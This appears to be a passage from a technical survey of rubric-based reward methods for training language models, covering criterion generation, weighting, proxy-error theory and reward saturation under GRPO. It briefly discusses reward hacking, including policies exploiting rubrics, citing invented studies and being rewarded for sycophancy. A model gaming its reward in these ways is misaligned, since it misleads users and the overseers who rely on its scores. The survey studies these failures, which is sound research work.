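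The method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), writes a rubric for one prompt at a time:

1. *Propose* criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. *Split* any criterion that more than two of the eight answers meet into narrower ones.
3. *Filter* out criteria that favour an answer from the small Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o, and criteria that overlap with others.
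4. *Repeat* the splitting and filtering until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. *Weight* what remains.

On JudgeBench, a test of judging difficult answer pairs, this expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. In the antibiotics example, at least four answers meet each of the five candidate criteria, so RRD would split them all, even B, which separates the top and bottom tiers perfectly. Splitting B would produce criteria like E. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that too much splitting can yield criteria about quirks of the sample answers, and they rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit this. They also recommend turning off the model-strength filter where people may prefer the weaker model's caution or brevity.

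For the weights, the ideal choice depends on $\mu$, which can't be calculated without knowing which answers are better. RRD instead estimates $\Sigma$ from the marks and sets

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is called *whitening*: it transforms the criteria so that they no longer correlate, then weights the transformed criteria equally.

B and E agree completely, so their covariance matrix has no inverse, which whitening requires. Suppose instead that they correlate at 0.9, and that D correlates with each at 0.5, as B and D do in the original marks. Whitening then gives B and E weights of 0.31 each and D a weight of 0.38. Warning signs account for 62% of the total instead of 67%, so most of the double counting remains. Marks alone also can't show why two criteria correlate. B and D may correlate only because good answers tend to contain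 both points.

The table shows accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs, with the same model writing and applying the rubric:

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| RRD, weights assigned by the model | 72.4% | 63.5% |
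| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 64.8% |

For GPT-4o, most of the improvement came from showing the generator sample answers. Splitting and filtering criteria added 3.2 points, and whitening added another 3.3. Using whitened weights instead of model-assigned ones got only three more pairs right. Whitening helped more when RRD generated more criteria. When RRD stopped after 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy was 73.1% with whitened weights and 66.3% with equal weights.

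The source of the answers given to the generator mattered even more. With whitened weights, accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o was given only its own answers and 72.4% when it was given only Gemini's. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure to different styles of reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the stronger model's answers gave GPT-4o the correct solutions to JudgeBench's questions, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

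In policy training, RRD with whitened weights raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, from 77.9% to 82.8%. Equal weights raised it to 81.3%, and rubrics written from sample answers without splitting or filtering raised it to 79.2%. The headline 160% increase in reward during training is less informative because each method's reward came from its own rubric, and criteria that few answers meet at first leave more room for improvement.

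### Support Vector Rubrics: learning from the closest pairs

A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary depends on the examples nearest to it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to criteria by focusing on the preference pairs that are hardest to rank with the current rubric.

They start with about 36,600 preference pairs. A language model proposes two to six criteria for each pair, and the system merges similar ones into a shared bank. For criterion $i$, a judge compares two answers and gives a score $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25. The difference in pass or fail marks counts for up to 1, and the judge's view of which answer does better on that criterion counts for 0.25. The margin in favour of the preferred answer is

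$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the same for every prompt and cannot be negative. A small neural network computes the factor $\alpha_i(x)$ from the prompt's words and sets it to zero for most criteria. Training adjusts both to minimise $\log(1+e^{-F})$ over the pairs, plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicate criteria together.

Pairs that the rubric ranks wrongly, or correctly by a margin of 0.2 or less, become *support pairs*. For each one, a language model writes another answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The system keeps whichever inferior answer comes closest to winning and generates new criteria from these close comparisons. It then removes near-duplicates and any criteria that have little weight, are rarely selected and cover no support pairs. After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria. When judging, the system picks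 six of them based only on the prompt.

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs, many of which have misleading surface features. The judge GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% on it without a rubric and 59.0% with a rubric it wrote itself. The learned bank raised the score to 82.8%, close to the 83.1% reached with human-written rubrics. The score fell to 77.6% without the focus on support pairs and to 79.0% without the deliberately inferior answers. The bank also helped four other judges, which is good evidence that it did not just fit the judge used in training.

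How the selected criteria work together is less clear. Accuracy was already 81.5% with a single criterion per prompt, but fell to 64.3% when all six were weighted equally. One well-chosen criterion evidently accounted for most of the accuracy, and the other five mostly added noise when given the same weight. The selection is also odd. Over the whole evaluation, the system used the bank's 159 programming criteria 32 times and its 33 safety criteria 14,603 times, yet accuracy on programming pairs was 83.4%.

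The advantage nearly disappeared on three general benchmarks, where the judge averaged 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% without a rubric. Sun and colleagues did not use the bank to train a policy.

### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set weights is to ask a language model for a number per criterion, but the model then has to balance the whole list at once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the task by having a model compare every pair of criteria and decide which matters more for the prompt, without seeing any answers. The model makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and the result counts only if both decisions agree.

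The comparisons fill a matrix. If criterion $i$ matters more than $j$, entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed ratio such as 2 and $a_{ji}$ is its inverse. If neither matters more, both entries are 1. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the solution of

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

for the largest eigenvalue. When the comparisons are fully consistent, the weights have exactly the ratios in the matrix. If they conflict too much, for instance because B beats D, D beats A and A beats B, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons in view.

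In one of the paper's cases, the question is what the capital of France is. Under equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores a plain "Paris". Suppose the rubric has three criteria, for correctness, the heading and the closing. If correctness has twice the weight of each of the others, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the answers tie. If it has three times the weight, the right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

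This method handles importance better than it handles overlap. If the model rates B and E as equally important and both as more important than D, a ratio of 2 gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. B and E both concern warning signs, which then account for 80% of the score, compared with two-thirds under equal weights.

Yang and colleagues applied nine sets of weights to the same criteria and the same marks. The averages over their six benchmarks for five of them are:

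| Weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| A number from the model for each criterion | 73.2% |
| Importance levels, as Gunjal and colleagues use | 74.5% |
| Whitened, as in RRD | 74.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons of importance | 75.7% |

The comparison isolates the effect of weights well, and that effect is small. The winning method's lead may also be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose its ratio and consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. The method needs 90 model calls for ten criteria and 380 for twenty, not counting repeats. But the gain carried over to policy training, where Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 30.1% to 33.8% with equal weights and to 37.7% with pairwise weights.

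**Fitted weights.** Rankings of actual answers can reveal which criteria the ranker rewards. Gaebler and colleagues give an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the reward $\beta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ holds its scores on the criteria and $\beta$ their weights. For a ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n$, the Plackett–Luce model gives the probability

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{\exp\big(\beta^\top \phi(x,y_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}\exp\big(\beta^\top \phi(x,y_k)\big)}.$$

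Each factor is the probability of choosing the next answer from those that remain. With two answers, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the model finds the weights that make the observed rankings most likely. A weight of 1 means that one extra point on a criterion multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by $e$, about 2.7, if all other scores are equal.

The weights can show when a ranker's choices conflict with its instructions. The incentive for sycophancy mentioned in the first section came from Gemma 3's rankings, even though Anthropic's constitution, which guided the rankings, discourages sycophancy. The corresponding weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Fixing the sign of each weight in advance prevents such reversals while still letting the rankings determine its size. Gaebler and colleagues obtained similar results when they fixed the signs.

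A single criterion's weight can be misleading when criteria overlap. B and E have identical marks on all eight answers, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 1 and 1 fit as well as 3 and −1, although the −1 appears to penalise advice about high fever. If a criterion is missing, its weight can shift to another criterion that is often met in the same answers. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that training may push the policy towards behaviours the rubric leaves out.

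### Criteria for one prompt or for all

Fitting a criterion's weight requires many rankings that use that criterion. Gaebler and colleagues had about 800 rankings for 89 criteria. If a criterion is written for one prompt, its weight has to come from someone's judgement or from a few answers to that prompt. Whitening can also run short of data. For example, eight answers scored on twenty criteria give a covariance matrix with no inverse, so the method needs more answers or a numerical adjustment. Sharing criteria across prompts avoids this shortage, and people can review the whole list before training starts.

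A shared set of criteria loses detail, so the judge has to supply the facts itself, as with the abstract principles in OpenRubrics. Shared sets also reflect the data used to build them. Only 3.2% of the criteria in the Support Vector Rubrics bank concern safety, and the bank lowered the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 83.3% to 72.4%. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 81.9% on precise instructions, for which the bank has far more criteria.

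On RubricBench, this bank and rubrics that people wrote for each prompt had almost the same overall accuracy, but they disagreed on 27% of the pairs. The bank alone was right on 152 pairs, and the human rubrics alone were right on 155.

When a user wanted a personal statement polished, the bank's criteria on structure and coherence favoured a tidy list of suggestions, while the human rubric required a revised text. The bank had no criterion for whether an answer had done the task, but human rubrics sometimes rewarded incidental details. For a story-writing prompt, the human rubric's verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast item, so it failed to pick the better narrative.

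In Support Vector Rubrics, a language model can reword the selected criteria for each prompt, as long as their meaning stays the same. Rewording makes a general criterion easier to apply, but it can't add facts that the judge lacks.

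## Which quality levels should be compared?

The criteria a generator finds depend on how far apart the answers are in quality. In the antibiotics example, comparing the top tier with the bottom one quickly yields "names warning signs that need a doctor". The order of those tiers is hardly in doubt, but a capable generator might have produced that criterion without the comparison. Answers 1 and 2 are both in the top tier, and length is the only one of the five candidate criteria that distinguishes them. The generator has to find a finer difference, such as whether the answer says how long a cold lasts, and it is much less certain which answer is better.

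Existing methods compare different quality levels. OpenRubrics mostly contrasts the best answer with the worst, Hong and colleagues contrast a teacher with its student, and ARBOR uses one pair that is far apart in quality and one that is close. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing the best available answers with each other, based on a calculation of where errors in a reward do the most damage.

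### Why errors at the top cost more

Reinforcement learning often maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities for answers differ. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factor for an answer with reward 1 is 148 times the factor for an answer with reward 0. At $\beta = 0.02$, the ratio is about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

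Zhang and colleagues then take true quality as uniform between 0 and 1. This is harmless if quality means a percentile, so that an answer of quality 0.9 beats 90% of what the starting policy would write. The starting average is therefore 0.5. The reward used in training, called the *proxy*, is also uniform, but it may put answers in the wrong order. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of answers with proxy reward $u$, the trained policy has an expected quality of

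$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}.$$

The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so every such proxy moves the policy equally far. A perfect proxy has $g(u) = u$ and gives 0.807 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.98 at $\beta = 0.02$. Always picking the best of 4 answers would give roughly the first value, and the best of 49 roughly the second.

Now suppose the proxy reverses the top 10%. Then $g(u) = u$ up to 0.9 and $1.9 - u$ above it, so the very best answers get a reward of 0.9 while those at the 90th percentile get 1. The loss comes entirely from this range:

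$$\frac{\int_{0.9}^{1} (2u - 1.9)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

It is 0.003 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.061 at $\beta = 0.02$. The same formula gives the expected quality for other faulty proxies:

| What the proxy does | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orders every answer correctly | 0.807 | 0.980 |
| Reverses the top 10% | 0.803 | 0.919 |
| Reverses the bottom 10% | 0.807 | 0.980 |
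| Reverses the bottom 90% | 0.493 | 0.974 |
| Ranks the worst 1% above everything else | 0.768 | 0.597 |

Reversing the order of the top 10% does $e^{0.9/\beta}$ times as much harm as reversing the bottom 10%, which is 90 times as much even at $\beta = 0.2$. With a weak penalty, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs to rank the best answers correctly but can get much of the rest wrong.

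That conclusion depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the proxy that is accurate only for the top tenth of responses makes the policy slightly worse. The policy stays close to its starting point at this setting and still gives mostly ordinary answers, so the reward has to rank those correctly too.

### What the calculation leaves out

The last row of the table satisfies the theorem's conditions but doesn't fit its usual summary. The proxy's scores are wrong only for the worst 1% of answers, yet expected quality falls from 0.98 to 0.60 because those answers now earn the highest rewards. The result depends on accuracy among the answers that the *proxy* scores highly, which may include both excellent answers and poor ones that exploit the rubric. Comparing excellent answers with one another improves accuracy on the excellent ones but does little to correct the scores of the poor ones.

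A more doubtful assumption is that the proxy depends only on true quality, so that equally good answers always get the same reward. A real rubric score also depends on length, phrasing, whether the answer happens to include a listed fact, and similar factors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead models the proxy as true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in reward is a gain in true quality, and errors at the top have no special importance. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily large reward with no gain in quality.

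Rubrics avoid that extreme, since a weighted average of criteria can't exceed 1. The independence assumption is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues think real reward errors violate it, and in a rubric the assumption would fail whenever padding an answer to meet more criteria also makes the answer worse.

Rubrics are also more likely to give good answers the same score than to reverse their order. The theorem excludes such ties by keeping the proxy uniform. If the proxy gave the whole top tenth the same reward, expected quality at $\beta = 0.02$ would be about 0.95, so a tie lowers it roughly half as much as a reversal does.

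### The refinement loop

*Chasing the Tail* turns the argument into a procedure for each prompt:

1. The generator writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers from strong models with the current rubric.
3. The generator reads the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to distinguish them. It may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
4. The judge rescores the pool with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

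The generator's input shows that the current rubric can't distinguish between good responses, but not which of the two is better. The generator has to pick one, and no later step checks its choice. In the terms used earlier, the loop creates spread between the two best answers without testing for separation.

In one published case, a young girl had repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The answer that mentioned imaging scored 25 out of 27, and the other scored 22. Rewarding imaging is sensible, but the lower-scoring answer explained more fully how an infection of the tear sac could have spread, and the revision gave it no extra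 credit for this. A physician might reasonably have ranked either answer first.

### Results in three domains

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the generator and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge during training. They trained the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO and 16 rollouts per prompt. They used 5,000 training prompts from each of two general collections, 5,000 for health, and 1,147 for finance. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse condition used a pool of 16 answers per prompt from a set of 16 leading models.

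The table shows how often the trained policy beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner. The last two columns give scores on HealthBench and the finance part of PRBench, two benchmarks with criteria written by experts.

| Source of the rubric | General (filtered) | General (LMArena) | Health | Finance | HealthBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
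| No training | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 33.5 | 29.6 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 35.1 | 30.2 |

Pairs of great answers beat pairs of good answers everywhere, though by only 0.3 points on LMArena. In health and finance, increasing the number of pairs from one to four helped more than improving the answers from good to great. No run used four good pairs, so repeated refinement might account for much of the total gain regardless of answer quality. Diversity added 3 points in health and a point or less elsewhere, which could be chance.

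A larger limitation is that the experiment varied the quality level of the pairs, but the two answers in each pair were always close in quality. It therefore can't show that comparing answers of similar quality works better than comparing answers far apart in quality. QUBRIC, which contrasts a teacher's answer with the policy's, also found gains.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to rule out disagreement between the source of the reward and the final judge, so the win rates measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's own preferences. The two benchmarks are a better guide to quality. On them, the full method gained 5.1 points in health and 3.3 in finance over rubrics written from the prompt alone. The single good pair slightly raised the health win rate but lowered the HealthBench score. But both benchmarks also score answers against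 lists of criteria, so they may favour a policy that has learned to cover many points.

An ordinary reward model trained on pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers, with preferences from GPT-4.1, produced a health policy that scored 28.0 on HealthBench. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers led to a score of 30.4. This supports the idea that, at least with 5,000 pairs, written criteria transfer better than a learned score from strong models' answers to those of a weaker policy.

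Longer training runs supported the theory more directly. With the initial rubrics or rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly, a sign of reward hacking. With rubrics refined on four diverse pairs, the decline came much later.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 45.8% with one great pair and 49.2% with four. On pairs from the untrained policy, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. The theory predicts this pattern, but they counted ties as errors. If a fifth of the pairs tied, breaking those ties at random would add 10 points, so much of the gain could come just from finer scores that produce fewer ties.

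Good and great pairs also produced similar types of refinement. Penalties came slightly more often from good pairs (56.5%), and splitting a complex criterion into parts came slightly more often from great pairs (55.9%). Most other types were divided almost evenly between the two.

### Another group's test

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) reran the method as a baseline for its own. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics, which removes the overlap between rubric writer and judge. Accuracy averaged 76.0% over nine sets of answer pairs, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone. About half of that improvement came from one set of reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 84.2%. On two sets of chat pairs, it hardly changed or fell slightly. As with RRD, the strong answers may simply have given the rubric writer the solutions.

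They also trained three policies and used GPT-4.1 to judge the results. For every policy, rubrics from the refinement loop did better than prompt-only rubrics on all three benchmarks, by 0.1 to 3.9 points after the benchmarks' corrections for length and style. The gains are modest, but the researchers had no stake in the method.

### Can anyone order two excellent answers?

The case for comparing responses of similar quality is weaker if their order is unreliable. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs of outputs written to differ by one quality level on average. The output intended to be better won 58% of the time when GPT-5.4 compared the two directly and 45% when it scored them with rubrics. Ties may explain why the rubric figure is below half.

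Rubric generators also seem to capture what makes answers worse more accurately than what makes them better. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) altered answers to make them better or worse and checked whether scores from generated rubrics changed as scores from expert rubrics did. All three generators matched the experts more closely when answers got worse. Only Claude Opus 5's rubrics led to significantly better answers by the experts' standard. This supports the claim in *Chasing the Tail* that rubrics are weakest on the best answers, but it also suggests that asking a generator to compare excellent answers won't reliably fix the problem.

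The closest possible comparison is between two versions of one answer that differ only in whether they meet a single criterion. Yang and colleagues use such pairs to decide whether a criterion belongs in the rubric. A model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible to make it fail the criterion, and a judge picks the better version.

This goes wrong when the edit removes too much. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Cutting those steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", which loses the comparison because it has no justification. So the method adds a comparison that starts from an answer written to be as strong as possible while failing the criterion. Here, the reasoning in that answer is that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that reasoning into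 two steps doesn't improve the answer, so the system rejects the criterion.

Using both comparisons gave 79.2% accuracy on the nine sets, against 76.1% without the strong alternative answer and 77.3% with only the comparison that uses it. In the thrombosis case, the same test would be whether adding the scan improves an otherwise excellent answer. That is easier to decide than which of two different excellent answers is better, though it still relies on a model's judgment.

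### RubricHub: making criteria harder

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea on a larger scale, in a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Several leading models each write a rubric from the prompt and a reference answer, and the system merges these rubrics. It then takes two of the highest-scoring answers and generates stricter criteria that the better one should pass and the other should fail. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle a particular edge case in time proportional to the input's length.

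Unlike the loop in *Chasing the Tail*, this step runs once and only adds criteria. The basic ones stay as they were. Li and colleagues measured the effect of each stage by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the resulting rubrics:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by one model | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Plus reference answers and written principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
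| Plus merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Plus harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The harder criteria added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. These gains may not come from using the top two answers, because the final rubrics also have more criteria. A fair control would add the same number of criteria without showing the generator those answers.

Even the large Qwen3-235B model averages only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that there is room to improve. A low score shows that a rubric is hard to satisfy, but irrelevant demands would also make it hard. The training results are better evidence. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2.

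### When the policy can't reach the top

A policy at the start of training may rarely meet a criterion that separates two excellent answers. If each rollout has a 1% chance of meeting it, only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success, and the criterion gives no training signal in the other 85%. At a 20% chance per rollout, 97% of groups contain a success.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves a general version of this point. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, even if the reward orders every pair of answers correctly. The paper also proves that the best reward can differ from one starting policy to another, so a rubric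 that suits a strong policy may barely improve a weak one.

In their experiments, a 2.8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11 than from rewards with variances of 0.31 to 0.63 that ordered only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. In longer runs, gains from the inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner, and those rewards could start to do harm. This fits the table of faulty proxies above, where errors at the top matter little at first but a lot later.

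The experiment's result doesn't apply exactly to GRPO. Training with the accurate reward was slow because Razin and colleagues had compressed the differences between its scores. GRPO would partly undo this by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but the division doesn't help when every rollout in a group gets the same reward.

Both methods for sharpening rubrics have some protection against this. RubricHub keeps its basic criteria, and the revised rubric in the thrombosis case still rewarded the right diagnosis, so a weak policy can still earn some reward. Li and colleagues also fine-tune the policy on high-scoring answers from GPT-5.1 before reinforcement learning. On the chat benchmark ArenaHard, this raised the final score of the 4-billion-parameter policy from 29.9 to 54.5 and that of the 14-billion-parameter policy from 65.6 to 74.4. The weaker policy gained far more, as one would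 expect if it had been unable to meet the rubrics' criteria, though good examples would probably help a weak model in any case.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adjusts the criteria to the policy's current ability. A language model reads the policy's sampled answers and relaxes any criterion that is too hard, keeping its purpose and weight. A relaxed positive criterion gives credit for partial progress, and a relaxed penalty applies only to clear violations. In the thrombosis case, "requires urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis" might temporarily become "mentions that the diagnosis needs confirming".

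## Why do criteria stop telling responses apart as the model improves?

A criterion can stop telling responses apart because the model has learned to meet it. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group, so once every rollout meets the criterion, it gives none of them an advantage. This is called *saturation*.

Let $s_{ik}$ be the judge's mark for rollout $i$ on criterion $k$, $w_k$ the criterion's weight and $W$ the total positive weight. As the first section noted, a rollout's distance from the group mean is the weighted sum of its distances on each criterion:

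$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k\,(s_{ik} - \bar s_k).$$

If the rollouts all meet criterion $k$ or all fail it, every mark equals the average mark, so the term is 0 whatever the weight.

If each of eight rollouts independently meets a criterion with probability $p$, all eight meet it with probability $p^8$, which is 0.004 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.43 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99. Successful training on a criterion raises its pass rate, so the criterion gradually stops distinguishing responses. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts delays this only a little, because at a pass rate of 0.99 all 16 still meet the criterion 85% of the time.

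An average pass rate over many prompts understates the problem. If the pass rate is 1 on half the prompts and 0.8 on the other half, the average is 0.9, but all eight rollouts meet the criterion in 58% of groups, compared with 43% if the pass rate were 0.9 on every prompt.

### When only a small difference remains

A rubric for the antibiotics question might have three criteria: the answer says colds are viral (weight 5), names warning signs (weight 5) and opens with a one-sentence summary (weight 1). Early in training, all eight rollouts say colds are viral, four name warning signs and one opens with a summary. The summary adds 1/11 to that rollout's reward, or about 0.4 of the group's standard deviation.

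Later in training, all eight rollouts meet both of the important criteria, and still only one has a summary. The summary adds 1/11 as before, but that is now 3.0 standard deviations. The rollout with the summary gets an advantage of +2.65, and the others get −0.38. These advantages would be the same if the summary had a weight of 100 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

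*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this division as a source of bias and introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits it. Another variant, DAPO, drops groups whose rewards are all equal, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Neither variant creates a training signal from such groups.

The remaining difference in reward may also be a judge's mistake. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 within the group, it accounts for 94% of the variance in reward. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.03, quality accounts for only 26%, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps the update at full size. *RAGEN-2* (2026)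 proves that the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

How much harm this does in practice is less clear. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, and recommending an item that one of 40 people had named could get the same advantage as recommending one that all 40 had named. One training run diverged, but a run with a different model and a control on length did not, and the paper describes the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small experiment on school mathematics, a variant without the division beat the standard run by only 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points, about the difference between two runs of the same method.

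Mathematics is a poor test of the problem, though. When answers are either right or wrong, the standard deviation in a group of eight is either 0 or between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. A rubric with many criteria allows much smaller differences in score, which the division can amplify much more.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

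Without the division, learning is slow rather than noisy. Razin and colleagues proved, as the previous section described, that the minimum time for a given improvement grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly sampled answers. When it is small, the gradient is small too. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

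In the example above, when half the rollouts name warning signs, that criterion contributes a variance of $(5/11)^2 \times 0.25 = 0.052$. If the summary is the only criterion on which rollouts still differ, and half of them include one, the variance is 0.002. That is 25 times smaller, so the bound on training time is about 2.9 times higher.

The theorem covers plain policy gradients with exact gradients and very small steps, and it uses the variance under the starting policy. Applying it halfway through training means treating the checkpoint at that point as the starting policy.

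Low variance guarantees slow learning, but a policy can also learn the wrong things from a reward with high variance. One of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it raised that model's own score the most, but true quality did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. In their main experiment, an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the early gain in true reward, which made it a better predictor than variance alone. Replacing a saturated criterion with any criterion whose scores vary would therefore speed up training, but might not improve the responses.

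### Four situations that need different remedies

A weak or missing signal can have several causes:

| Situation | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout meets the criterion | All eight answers say colds are viral | Adding a stricter or different criterion |
| No rollout can yet meet the criterion | No answer mentions antibiotic resistance | Partial credit, or training on good examples first |
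| The rollouts are nearly identical | All eight give the same advice in almost the same words | More varied sampling, or skipping the prompt |
| No criterion covers a new behaviour | Some answers start citing invented studies | Reading the answers and writing a new criterion |

Discarding every criterion on which responses score about the same would also remove requirements the policy has yet to learn. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write video scripts and, during training, replaced only the criteria on which all eight scripts got full marks. They kept criteria with uniformly low scores because these may point to an unmet requirement. Some of these criteria may instead be impossible to meet or badly worded. A sensible test would be to check whether a stronger model's answer can meet them.

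No criterion can separate identical answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RACE that checks for similar answers whenever a group's rewards are nearly tied. It measures how many three-word sequences in the answers are distinct and how far apart the answers' embeddings are. If both figures are low, RACE attributes the tie to the answers, and otherwise to the rubric. The check doesn't show whether the answers all did well or all did badly, but their average reward does.

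A new behaviour that no criterion covers is the hardest to detect, because the scores can still look normal. If answers with invented studies also name more warning signs, they will score above average, and training will make invented studies more common. DR Tulu's penalty for copying retrieved text came from reading the rollouts, and statistics on the existing criteria would not have identified the copying.

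### How common saturation is

Chen and colleagues measured tied rewards in a setup where one Qwen3-8B model alternates between two jobs, answering prompts and writing rubrics, with a fixed number of training steps for each. At five checkpoints they sampled eight answers to each of the same 100 prompts:

| Training step | Groups with identical rewards | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
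| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

By step 1,000, the share of prompts that gave the policy no training signal had jumped to 44%. The policy's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 in the second half of training. The jump in prompts without a signal is probably more than sampling error, but it is based on one checkpoint. The two checkpoints with the most ties also had the most malformed rubrics, which may explain some of the increase.

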